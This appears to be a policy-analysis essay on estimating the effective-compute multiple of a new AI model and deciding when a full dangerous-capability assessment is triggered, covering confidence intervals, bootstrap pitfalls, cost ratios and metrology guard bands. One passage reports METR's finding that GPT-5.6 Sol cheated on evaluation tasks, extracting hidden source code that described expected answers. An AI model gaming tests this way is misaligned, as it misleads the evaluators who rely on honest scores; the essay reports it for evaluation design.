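Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, applied error propagation to curves for models that match images with text. For one large model they predicted an accuracy of 79.6%, with a 95% interval of 78.8% to 80.4%. An existing model of that size had scored 79.2%. As a forecast this is impressive. Read backwards, it is much less precise. Their curve needs 21% more compute to rise from 79.6% to 80.0%, so 0.8 points either way is a factor of about 1.5 in compute, and the miss of 0.4 points is a factor of about 1.2. (These factors are rough because the published accuracies are rounded.)

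Error propagation assumes that the fitted constants vary little enough for a straight-line approximation to be adequate. This assumption fails when the exponent α is poorly determined, because α is in the denominator and an estimate that is too small causes a much larger error in the multiple than one that is too large.

When D and α have normal errors, Fieller's theorem gives an exact confidence set for ln M = D/α. If the true value of ln M were r, the true value of D − rα would be zero. The developer therefore computes D − rα and its standard error for every candidate r, and keeps the candidates for which D − rα is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. With few runs, a larger number from Student's t distribution replaces 1.96. The condition is a quadratic inequality in r, and its solutions form the confidence set. The table applies both methods to the running example, with α = 0.05, a standard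 error of 0.015 in D, and no covariance.

| Standard error of the exponent | 95% interval by error propagation | 95% interval by Fieller's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.7x to 5.4x | 1.7x to 5.4x |
| 10% | 1.6x to 5.6x | 1.7x to 5.9x |
| 20% | 1.4x to 6.2x | 1.6x to 8.3x |
| 30% | 1.3x to 7.2x | 1.6x to 18x |

A 30% error in the slope is plausible for a small baseline series. In Ho and colleagues' 2025 data, the slope for LLaMA 3.1 was about 30% below the average of the three model families. A developer can use either method if the error is no more than about 10%. For larger errors, error propagation understates the upper end of the interval, which is the end that matters for a trigger.

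Von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, illustrate the theorem with a diagram. They plot the estimated denominator and numerator as a point, draw an ellipse around it to show the uncertainty, and draw the two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse. The slopes of those lines are the limits of the interval. As the ellipse gets closer to the vertical axis, where the denominator is zero, one line gets steeper and the upper limit rises sharply. If the ellipse crosses the axis, the confidence set has no finite upper limit. In the running example, this happens once the exponent's standard error exceeds 51%. The rule for models that cannot be placed on the curve has to cover this case.

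Von Luxburg and Franz say that practitioners often avoid Fieller's method because the unlimited intervals it can produce look absurd. But they cite proofs that any method that never produces an unlimited interval for a ratio can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level.

### The bootstrap

Error propagation and Fieller's theorem both require standard errors and assume that the errors are roughly normal. The bootstrap requires neither. The developer resamples the baseline runs with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then refits the curve and calculates the multiple. The developer repeats the whole procedure a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the multiples as the confidence interval.

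The bootstrap must also vary the new model's score. Resampling only the baseline runs captures uncertainty in the curve but omits the noise in the score that the developer looks up on it. Redrawing the test questions for both models in every repetition includes that noise.

The resampling scheme can make an interval too narrow. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports intervals from 100 refits, each to a random 90% of the runs drawn without replacement. Any two of these subsets share most of their runs, so the refits vary less than fits to new data would. For a simple average, the variance across subsets is (1 − 0.9)/0.9, or one-ninth, of the true sampling variance, so the estimated standard error is a third of what it should be. In the running example, a reduction of that size would lower the standard error from 0.30 to 0.10, and the 95% interval would run from 2.5x to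 3.6x. Without any improvement in the data, the whole interval would then be below the trigger.

*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) raises a different objection, that the spread of bootstrapped curves measures uncertainty about the curve's position but not how far a new training run will fall from it. With enough baseline runs, that spread shrinks towards zero while individual runs still scatter around the curve. The paper proposes conformal prediction instead, which predicts held-out runs from the others, records the errors, and uses their range as the interval for the next prediction. The held-out runs must lie in the direction of the extrapolation, so for a multiple they must be the largest runs. A one-sided 95% bound requires at least 19 held-out runs, and few developers have that many.

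The objection matters less for a trigger than for a forecast. A forecast concerns a model that has not been trained yet, so luck in training is part of the uncertainty. The multiple concerns a model that already exists. If that model came out unusually well, it really is more capable, so its good luck should count toward the estimate rather than be treated as error. Luck in the *baseline* runs is error, and a developer with only one run at each scale can estimate it only from the scatter around the curve. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) did not repeat its runs with different random seeds because pretraining costs too much, even though its largest models had only about a billion parameters.

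With so few runs, no method is guaranteed to produce 95% intervals that contain the true multiple 95% of the time. *Fiducial Inference for Random-Effects Calibration Models* (2025) tested several methods on a calibration problem from environmental chemistry, with 5,000 simulated datasets for each scenario. Nominal 95% intervals from the bootstrap and from normal approximations contained the true concentration far less than 95% of the time in some scenarios and nearly always in others. An AI developer can run the same check with very little compute. The developer invents a baseline curve and a new model with a multiple of exactly 4x, simulates noisy data and applies the whole procedure a few thousand times, and counts how often the interval contains 4x.

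### The Chinchilla intervals

The best-documented failure of a bootstrap in this field concerns the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. The law's central exponent describes how fast the optimal model size grows with compute. One of the paper's three methods fitted a formula to the final losses of more than 400 training runs and gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for this exponent.

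Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found the published interval implausibly narrow. They recovered the data for 240 runs from the position and colour of the points in one of the original paper's charts, refitted the formula, and bootstrapped the fit 4,000 times. Their standard error for the exponent was 0.018, which gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, or about 50 times as wide as the published one. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, they calculated that an interval as narrow as the published one would require about 600,000 training runs.

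One of the original paper's lead authors later explained that the fitting program had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the result so small that the optimiser stopped before it reached the best fit. This also happened in every bootstrap repetition, so the constants barely moved from their starting values and the narrow interval reflected little of the scatter in the data.

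The estimates themselves were also off, with a floor of 1.69 in the original fit and 1.82 in the refit. Besiroglu and colleagues also showed that rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text shifted part of the predicted reducible loss by about 13%. Rounding can also change a multiple. If α were 0.054 and a developer rounded it to 0.05, a model at 2.8x would come out at 3.0x.

Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, largely answered the objection that the new interval was wider because data taken from a chart are noisy. They decoded 115 runs from the drawing instructions stored in a chart's file, more precisely than anyone could trace them by hand, and got an interval about 0.045 wide. They also reproduced the false precision by starting every refit from the solution to the original data instead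 of fitting each resample afresh.

That shortcut is still in use. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes a bootstrap that starts each refit from the original solution and discards refits that fail. Starting there does no harm if the optimiser then runs until it converges, and nothing suggests that it didn't here. But readers can't check convergence without the data or the code. If a developer's program had the same error as Chinchilla's, the 0.30 in the running example would shrink to 0.006 and the interval would narrow to 2.96x–3.04x, which would give an officer no reason to look further.

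### Using the known compute ratio

The developer knows that the new model took exactly 1.5 times the raw compute of the old one, but none of these methods uses that fact. A Bayesian method can include it in a prior, which is a distribution of plausible values for the multiple, written down before seeing the scores. The developer then combines the prior with the measurement to get an updated distribution for the multiple. An interval taken from this distribution has a stated probability of containing the true value, which is how people often misread a confidence interval.

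If the developer assumes only that the new recipe is no worse than the old one, raw compute implies a multiple of at least 1.5x. This lower limit is almost certainly correct, but it adds almost nothing because the interval from the scores already starts at 1.7x. It also doesn't help determine whether the multiple has reached the trigger, which is at the upper end of the interval.

A more informative prior requires a guess at how much the recipe improved. If the models are six months apart, a published improvement rate of 2.7x a year centres the prior on 2.5x. If the prior has a standard deviation of 0.40 in ln M, weighting the prior and the measurement by their precision gives a combined estimate of 2.8x, with a 95% interval of 1.7x to 4.5x and a 7% chance that the model is at 4x or more. Another published rate, 16x a year, centres the prior on 6x and gives a combined estimate of 3.9x, with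 an interval of 2.4x to 6.2x and a 44% chance of 4x or more. Using the scores alone, with every value of ln M equally plausible beforehand, the chance of 4x or more is 17%.

Both Bayesian intervals are narrower than the one calculated from the scores alone, but a developer could defend either prior from the literature. A narrower interval is useful only if the prior is based on better evidence than published rates, such as the developer's own experiments on each change to the training recipe, and if the developer sets the prior before seeing the new model's scores.

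Priors can also help with the shape of the curve. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) presents a neural network trained on artificial curves, some with breaks in their slope. Given a few small-scale results, the network returns a distribution over how the real curve continues. The paper reports better-calibrated uncertainty on real scaling data than several rival Bayesian methods give. Unlike a bootstrap of a single formula, the network could account for a bend beyond the last baseline run, but only a bend of a kind that the artificial curves include.

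### A choice that outweighs the interval

Even a well-computed interval depends on decisions about what counts as a correct answer. In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. This is not an effective-compute multiple, but METR estimates it in a similar way, by fitting a curve to test results and solving for the task length that matches that success rate.

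The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had run in the same test software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
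| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest and nearly seven times the upper end of the lowest figure's interval. No amount of resampling under the first scoring rule would have produced a value like 270. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that carry the most information, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

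METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities led it to believe that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

The tests used to estimate a multiple can have the same problem. If a new model finds the answer key to some coding questions and the old model doesn't, the developer can mark those answers right, mark them wrong or drop them, and each choice gives a different confidence interval.

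### Reporting as an option in its own right

The least demanding reform keeps the trigger rule as it is and requires the developer to report the uncertainty in its estimate. "3.0x, with a 95% interval of 1.7x to 5.4x" is far more informative than "below 4x", but readers also need to know how the developer arrived at these figures.

A useful report has to describe the baseline, because the result is relative to it. Franke and colleagues found that their new architecture learned 1.4 times as fast as a standard one with a particular normalisation technique, and 2.0 times as fast as the standard one without it. Any new model also looks better against a badly tuned baseline, and *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* notes that scaling the training settings incorrectly produces a worse curve. So the developer should state how many baseline runs there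 were, how they were tuned, how large the biggest was, and how much larger the new model is. It should also publish the unrounded fitted constants.

The report should list the tests and their weights, explain how the developer scored doubtful answers, and give the multiple under each reasonable alternative, as METR did with its three time horizons. It should describe the interval method in enough detail for an outsider to repeat it, including what the developer resampled and how each refit started.

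The developer should also state what the interval leaves out. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) states in one sentence that its intervals do not include uncertainty from training seeds or from fitting the scaling laws. For a multiple, the developer would mention a possible bend in the curve past the last baseline run and any gains from post-training. It should roughly estimate the size of these errors where it can, because "post-training may add a factor of 1.3" is more useful to a reader than a general warning that the estimate is uncertain, which applies to every model.

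Most of this takes little compute. Resampling uses answers and training runs that the developer already has, and refitting a curve to a few points takes seconds. New baseline runs take much more. In the running example, the old model used the baseline recipe, so the curve's top point, at 10²⁵ operations, needs no new run. Repeating a run at 10²⁴ operations three times, to measure chance variation in training, would take 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 20% of the compute that went into the new model.

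Confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle, because competitors would learn from the fitted constants how efficient a company's recipes are. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. A developer could give the full report to a regulator or an auditor and publish only the estimate, the interval and the list of omissions.

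Published intervals also create a track record. When a developer later trains baseline models at a larger scale, it can recalculate its old multiples and see whether the earlier intervals contained the new values. If four of its first ten 95% intervals missed, outsiders would know to distrust the eleventh. If the developer had published only "below 4x" and that turned out to be wrong, nobody could judge whether it had been overconfident or unlucky.

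A reporting requirement does not, however, determine whether a model gets the full assessment. Given an estimate of 3.0x and an interval of 1.7x to 5.4x, one officer could waive the assessment because the best estimate is below the 4x trigger, while another could order it because 4x is well inside the interval. Both would have reported honestly and complied with the requirement. A narrower interval would help only if it excluded 4x, and for a model close to the trigger that could take more precision than is achievable. Someone still has to choose which number to compare with 4x, and the right choice depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to spend a month testing a harmless one.

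## What a missed assessment and a needless one cost

With an estimate of 3.0x and a trigger of 4x, a developer can make either of two mistakes. It can skip the full assessment when the true multiple is 4x or more, or carry one out when the true multiple is lower. Nobody observes the true multiple, so no rule avoids both mistakes, and making one rarer makes the other more common.

### The break-even probability

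Let p be the probability that the true multiple is at or above the trigger, C_M the cost of a missed assessment and C_N the cost of a needless one. Both are extra costs compared with the right decision, so an assessment that the model really needs counts as zero. A developer who skips the assessment has an expected cost of p·C_M. One who carries it out has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_N. Assessing is therefore cheaper on average when

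p > C_N / (C_M + C_N).

The developer needs to judge only how many times worse a missed assessment is than a needless one, not how bad each is on its own. Medical statisticians evaluate diagnostic tests the same way. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. According to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, a patient who wants treatment at a 5% risk considers a missed disease 19 times as bad as unnecessary treatment.

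In the running example, p is about 17% if every value of ln M was equally plausible before the measurement. The full assessment is then worth running if a miss is more than 0.83/0.17, or about 4.9, times as bad as a needless assessment. The developer would narrowly decline to assess by the standard of the man in the biopsy example, but would clearly assess by the 5% standard. The break-even ratio depends heavily on the prior. The two priors based on published rates of progress gave probabilities of 7% and 44%, which put the ratio at about 14 and 1.3 respectively.

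Working backwards through the formula gives the ratio that a policy implies. A developer who compares the best estimate with 4x assesses only when p reaches 50%, which is sensible only if the two mistakes are equally bad, and few people seem to believe they are. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, says that missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than extra testing, so developers may lean towards assessing too many models. The report does not say how much worse the consequences are.

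### What a needless assessment uses up

The time and money a full assessment takes depend on how thorough it is. The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of test. Comparing a new model's automated benchmark scores with those of an older model takes days. Checking whether a model supplies a particular skill that novices lack and would need to cause serious harm takes a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the results are unclear. The most realistic tests simulate a large part of an attack, for example by having biology novices attempt a safe stand-in for it with and without the model's help. These are so expensive that the Forum suggests running them periodically instead of for every model.

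The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives outside evaluators at least 20 business days for most models, close to the month that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allows for a full assessment. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators had only one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that in three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Longer access takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The model may also change during that time, so that the evaluators have tested a different version from the one the company releases.

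A month of testing doesn't have to delay a model's release by a month. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers install safeguards strong enough for any plausible result and finish the detailed tests during a limited release. If the model is harmless, the main downsides are then staff time and some unnecessary restrictions.

Staff time is scarce, though, so a needless assessment can do real damage. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In the same review, it reported that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models as a result, and did not blame the gap on overwork. But the same few specialists carry out both needless and necessary assessments.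 If they spend a month on a harmless model and then have to rush the next assessment, they are more likely to miss a dangerous capability.

Conclusive assessments also take more time and work than they used to. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the tests could no longer support a strong argument that the risk was low, though they did not show that it was high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end.

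An early assessment is still partly useful because it resets the multiple to 1, so the next one isn't due until effective compute has grown fourfold from there. At ninefold growth a year, the baseline rate in the example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), assessing at 3x instead of 4x moves that assessment and every later one about seven weeks earlier, or a fifth of the usual interval. One early assessment therefore adds about a fifth of an assessment to the team's long-run workload. Even a developer who always assessed at 3x would carry out only 26% more assessments.

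Some researchers would accept a far greater burden than that. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers having evaluators work inside AI companies continuously, which would tie up staff on both sides and leave the company to manage the risks to its security and trade secrets. The paper still concludes that continuous assessment is probably already warranted at the present pace of progress, and expects few cases in which systems change too slowly to justify it. It doesn't estimate the harm from a missed assessment or the burden of a needless one, but its judgement implies that the harm is much greater.

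### How long a capability can go unnoticed

A missed assessment delays the discovery of whatever it would have found. If a fault in the method makes the developer estimate a true 4x model at 3x, the developer will not measure 4x until the true multiple is 5.3x. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, that takes another seven weeks, or longer if no new model is ready by then.

Version 2.2 limits the delay with its six-month clock, but the limit is not strict. A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observed that the policy does not specify how "routinely" Anthropic must test, so the assessment might not have begun when the six months are up. If the assessment begins promptly and takes a month, a capability that appears just after the previous one could stay unexamined for seven months. In that time, effective compute grows 3.6-fold at the baseline rate,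 or 13-fold if progress is twice as fast.

Even a full assessment can fail to find what is there. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this. They place danger on a single scale and give the tests at each level u a detection rate r(u). Tests aimed above a model's true level always fail, so there are no false alarms. The highest level that any test demonstrates is the estimate of how dangerous the model is. If the true level y has passed a threshold y*, the probability that no test has yet revealed the crossing is

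exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

With a constant rate k, the chance of remaining ignorant is exp(−k(y − y*)), which falls exponentially as the model moves past the threshold. In the simulations the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5 unless stated otherwise, and danger rises by 1 in each time step.

| Detection rate | Average delay, if testers detect the crossing | Chance of never detecting it |
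|---|---|---|
| High throughout | 0.5 steps | negligible |
| A quarter as high throughout | 1.5 steps | just under 10% |
| High up to level 6, very low beyond | just under 0.5 steps | about 10% |
| A quarter as high up to level 6, very low beyond | 1.27 steps | 40% |
| Very low beyond level 6, with the threshold above that level | about 1 step | over 80% |

The average delays vary much less than the chances of missing the crossing. They also make the testing look better than it is, because they leave out crossings that are never detected. That is why the delay is shorter in the fourth row than in the second, even though the testing is worse.

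The table suggests that how much a developer loses by skipping an assessment depends on how good the assessment is. A developer whose tests are weak at the levels that matter loses little by skipping them, and would do better to spend the month building stronger ones. Bova and colleagues also warn that evaluators who sample few of the jumps in capability learn less about how danger grows with progress, and that their estimates may suddenly fall far behind. A trigger rule that often skips assessments has the same drawback.

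The numbers themselves cannot go into the break-even formula, because Bova and colleagues chose them for illustration, do not say how many months a time step lasts and do not model harm. They looked at published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, but found detection rates hard to infer from them. Real tests also produce false alarms.

Still, the model's structure helps show what a given cost ratio requires. Suppose that one in 50 models past the trigger has crossed a danger level, and that a full assessment would reveal this 60% of the time. The expected harm from a missed assessment is then 1.2% of the harm that early discovery would prevent. To justify assessing the model in the running example, the harm prevented by early discovery must be about 400 times the cost of a needless assessment. For a 5% tolerance, it must be about 1,600 times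 that cost. This harm is an average, since most dangerous capabilities that go unnoticed for a few months will probably not lead to a catastrophe. But the catastrophes Anthropic has in mind are enormous. One danger level in version 3.4 concerns weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of Covid-19. Avoiding a small chance of contributing to such a catastrophe would be worth many months of testing.

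The ratio also varies from model to model. The Frontier Model Forum points out that if a model is far from any danger level, even a large error in the comparison does not suggest that it is close to one. Missing an assessment of such a model may do almost no harm. The ratio also depends on how a company uses the model. A company can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, which helps if harm builds up gradually, but not if it comes suddenly or someone has stolen the model. Some capabilities, such as acting autonomously or deceiving evaluators, could be dangerous before any release.

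The developer pays for needless assessments, while the public bears most of the harm from missed ones. A developer that applies the break-even rule honestly to its own costs will therefore assess less often than the public would want.

### Why the cost does not jump at 4x

The break-even rule assigns the same penalty to every missed assessment, whether the true multiple is 4.1x or 9x, and no penalty to leaving a 3.9x model unassessed. Nothing known about AI models supports a jump in the penalty at 4x. That figure is a convention, as OpenAI's 2x trigger and Google DeepMind's 6x trigger suggest.

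A dangerous capability may well appear abruptly. A model might be unable to guide a novice through making a weapon until it gains one last skill. But nobody knows in advance how much more effective compute than the last assessed model this would take, so the probability that a model has passed that point rises gradually with the multiple. The obligation to assess, however, begins abruptly at 4x. A company that skips an assessment at 4.1x has broken its published policy, and a regulator may have good reason to penalise that however small the overshoot.

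If harm grows with the overshoot, a narrow miss does little harm. In the running example, if the true multiple is above 4x, there is an even chance that it is below about 4.5x. Growing from 4x to 4.5x takes roughly three weeks at ninefold growth a year. Treating every value near 4x strictly therefore adds little safety. Needless assessments also waste less effort near the trigger, because the developer would soon have had to do the work anyway.

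The probability of a large overshoot, however, depends heavily on the standard error. The table keeps the estimate at 3.0x and changes only the standard error.

| Standard error of ln M | Chance of 4x or more | Chance of 6x or more | Chance of 8x or more | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.8% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 35 |
| 0.30 | 17% | 1% | 0.05% | 4.9 |
| 0.60 | 32% | 12% | 5% | 2.2 |

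Raising the standard error from 0.30 to 0.60 nearly doubles the chance that the model is above the trigger, but it makes an effective-compute multiple of 8x or more about a hundred times as likely.

The break-even rule doesn't account for this. Take a second model with an estimate of 2.25x and a standard error of 0.60. Its chance of being at or above 4x is also 17%, so the rule treats it like the model in the running example. Yet its chance of being at 8x or more is 1.7%, compared with 0.05% for the first model. If harm is proportional to the logarithm of the overshoot, the second model's expected harm is twice as large, and if harm grows faster than that, the gap is wider. A better rule would average the harm of skipping the assessment over all plausible multiples and compare that average with the cost of assessing. But this requires a guess at how harm grows, and such a guess is hard to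 defend in a published policy. A developer who can't make that guess can at least treat an imprecise estimate as more worrying than a precise one with the same chance of exceeding 4x.

### What a more precise estimate is worth

The developer can also measure the multiple again before deciding whether to assess the model. If the estimate stays at 3.0x and the standard error falls to 0.15, the probability of 4x or more drops from 17% to about 3%. Skipping the assessment is then better unless a missed assessment is at least 35 times as bad as a needless one.

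Measuring again is useful, however, because it could move the estimate from 3.0x. Suppose a miss costs ten times as much as a needless assessment. On the present evidence the developer should assess, and its expected cost is 0.83 times that of a needless assessment. If it first repeats the whole measurement three times and averages all four results, the standard error halves. It should then assess if the new estimate is about 3.3x or higher, which has a 37% chance of happening. The combined expected cost of misses and needless assessments falls to 0.30 on the same scale. The extra measurements are therefore worth about half the cost of a needless assessment, provided they do not delay the decision for long.

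Whether repeating the measurement costs less than that depends on the source of the noise, because extra test questions are cheap but extra baseline runs are expensive. The calculation also assumes all the error is random. If 0.20 of the 0.30 is systematic error (the two parts combine as the square root of the sum of their squares), four measurements reduce the standard error only to 0.23. With the estimate still at 3.0x, the probability that the model is at or above the trigger is then 10%, and more measurements cannot bring it below about 7.5%.

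## Acting on the upper bound

A policy can specify in advance that a developer must compare the trigger with the upper bound of the estimated multiple instead of the point estimate. The developer may then skip the full assessment only if the upper bound is below the trigger. In the running example, the point estimate is only 3.0x, but the one-sided 95% upper bound is 4.9x, so the developer has to assess the model.

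### What the rule changes

With a standard error of 0.30, the upper bound is 1.64 times the point estimate, so it stays below 4x only if the point estimate is below about 2.4x. Call that value the waiver limit. For a trigger T and a standard error s in ln M,

waiver limit = T · exp(−1.645·s).

The table gives the probability that a developer carries out a full assessment, for models whose true multiple is known by assumption.

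| True multiple | Point estimate compared with 4x, standard error 0.30 | Upper bound compared with 4x, standard error 0.30 | Upper bound compared with 4x, standard error 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | under 0.1% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 2x | 1% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 3x | 17% | 75% | 39% |
| 4x | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 5x | 77% | 99% | 99.9% |

A developer who uses the point estimate fails to assess half of the models whose true effective compute is at 4x. Using the upper bound reduces that to 5%, but the developer then needlessly assesses a quarter of the models at 2x and three-quarters of those at 3x.

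Halving the standard error raises the waiver limit to about 3.1x. Needless assessments of models at 2x then almost disappear, while the chance of missing a model at 4x stays at 5%. If the estimate in the running example were still 3.0x, its upper bound would be 3.8x and the developer could skip the assessment. Under the point-estimate rule, a model exactly at the trigger has a 50% chance of escaping assessment, whatever the standard error.

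### Guard bands

Factories face the same decision when a part's measured size is close to the edge of its specification. *Evaluation of measurement data* (OIML, 2012), a metrology guide also known as JCGM 106, describes two common rules. Under simple acceptance, the inspector passes any part whose measured value is within the limit. Guarded acceptance requires the value to be inside the limit by at least a set distance, called the guard band. The upper-bound rule is guarded acceptance with a guard band from 2.4x to 4x.

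Metrologists call the chance of passing a bad part the consumer's risk, because that mistake often harms the customer, and the chance of rejecting a good part the producer's risk. Missing a needed assessment is like passing a bad part, and running a needless one is like rejecting a good part. A wider guard band therefore makes missed assessments less likely but needless ones more likely.

Simple acceptance is also called "shared risk", because producer and customer agree to share the consequences of wrong decisions. The public has made no such agreement with AI developers. Even under simple acceptance, the parties usually limit how uncertain the measurement may be. In OIML's example from the verification of measuring instruments, twice the standard error may not exceed a third of the largest permitted error. If we treat the distance from 1x to 4x as the largest permitted error, the standard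 error of ln M may not exceed 0.23, and the running example exceeds that limit.

The guide also separates the risk for one item, given its measured value, from the risk across everything that a process will produce. The 17% chance that the model in the running example is at 4x or more is a risk of the first kind. The second kind depends on how many models come out near the trigger. Suppose the true multiples of a developer's new models centre on 2.5x, with a standard deviation of 0.40 in ln M. Of every 1,000 such models, 120 are truly at or above 4x. Using the point estimate, the developer misses about 35 of them and needlessly assesses about 90 others. Using the upper bound, it misses about 2 and needlessly assesses about 400. Each miss avoided costs about ten needless assessments. (The true price is probably lower, because every assessment resets the multiple to 1.)

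ISO 14253-1, the international standard for checking machined parts and measuring equipment, used to set the guard band at two standard errors, which corresponds to a waiver limit of 2.2x and at most a 2.3% chance of passing a bad part. The third edition, ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017), instead requires that an accepted part conform with 95% probability. If the error is normal and much narrower than the specification, the guard band is then 1.65 standard errors. The factor of two had come from a two-sided 95% interval, but a part near one limit can fail only on that side, so manufacturers had been rejecting more good parts than a 5% risk required. A developer who compares the trigger with the top of a two-sided 95% interval, 5.4x in the running example, makes the same mistake. A policy should therefore specify which bound to use.

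The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023), which adopts the ISO text unchanged, also contains the principle behind the rule, that measurement uncertainty always counts against the party doing the verifying. A supplier must subtract the guard band from the specification to prove that a part conforms, while a customer must add it to prove that the part does not.

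A regulator who measures with the same standard error of 0.30 needs an estimate of about 6.6x to prove that an unassessed model was at 4x or more. If the estimate is between 2.4x and 6.6x, the developer can't prove that the model was below 4x, and the regulator can't prove that it wasn't. The policy can avoid this enforcement gap by requiring an assessment whenever the upper bound is 4x or more. The regulator then has to show only that the developer's upper bound, correctly calculated, was at or above 4x.

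### The burden of proof

The argument for the rule runs as follows.

1. A developer who wants to skip a full assessment should have to show that the model is below the trigger.
2. A missed assessment is much worse than a needless one, so the developer should have to show this with high confidence.
3. An upper bound below the trigger shows it with that confidence.
4. Therefore the developer should skip the assessment only if the upper bound is below the trigger.

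The conclusion follows, but critics can attack each premise.

One objection to placing the burden of proof on the developer is that authorities often carry it themselves. In an example from OIML, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard error of 2%, so police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding can ticket only those measured at 107 km/h or more. Another OIML example is closer to the effective-compute trigger because it involves a quick test that comes before a more thorough one. A laboratory screens farm animals for nandrolone, a banned steroid that also occurs naturally in some of them. The threshold is 2.00 micrograms per litre, but the laboratory treats a sample as suspect only at 2.37 or more, so that it can be 95% sure the threshold has been passed. By analogy, a developer would have to do a full assessment only when the *lower* bound of the multiple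 reached 4x.

Metrology does not settle which way the guard band should point. OIML regards the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences. An AI developer controls the measurement, unlike a driver, who can't improve the police radar, or a farmer, who can't make the laboratory more precise. The developer chooses the tests, pays for the baseline runs and sees all the data. If doubt counted in its favour, it would gain by measuring badly. A full assessment is also not a penalty, and Anthropic already accepted this burden inside the assessment itself. The reply would be much weaker if a regulator measured the multiple, because the developer could then do little about the error and the argument would have to rest on the consequences alone.

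Missing a needed assessment is plausibly worse than running a needless one, but how much worse is uncertain. A 95% bound fits someone who regards a miss as 19 times as bad as a needless assessment, if all values of ln M were equally plausible beforehand. A critic may accept that ratio for a model close to a danger level but reject it for one far below. The developer could therefore base the confidence level on the results of the last full assessment. An 80% bound puts the waiver limit at 3.1x, which might suit a model family that was far from danger when last examined, while a 99% bound puts it at 2.0x. The developer must choose the level before it sees the new estimate. The ISO standard allows supplier and customer to depart from 95% if they agree in writing.

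Whether the bound deserves the stated confidence is a harder matter, and two uses of upper bounds in safety regulation help show why.

### Contaminated soil and reactor cooling

The US Environmental Protection Agency has long used an upper bound to judge the danger from polluted land. Inspectors can sample the soil in only a limited number of places, so they never learn the true average concentration of a chemical. EPA (1992) therefore told risk assessors to use the 95% upper confidence limit of the average, to be reasonably sure of not underestimating it. More samples bring the limit closer to the sample average, which gives whoever is responsible for the site a reason to take them. According to the guidance, fewer than ten samples per area give a poor estimate of the average, and 20 to 30 give a fairly consistent one.

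The confidence level varies between regulators. *Calculating Site Specific Average Exposure*, from the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality, describes the 90% limit as a common choice. For effective compute, a 90% bound would put the waiver limit at 2.7x and miss a tenth of the models truly at 4x.

The EPA guidance includes a worked example with 15 measurements of chromium, which range from 10 to 1,300 milligrams per kilogram and average 175. The upper limit is 325 if the assessor assumes a normal distribution, and 502 if the assessor assumes a lognormal distribution, which fits these skewed data better. The same samples could therefore pass or fail a clean-up standard of 400, depending on which distribution the assessor assumes. Ten years later, EPA's *Calculating Upper Confidence Limits for Exposure Point Concentrations at Hazardous Waste Sites* (2002) added alternative methods.

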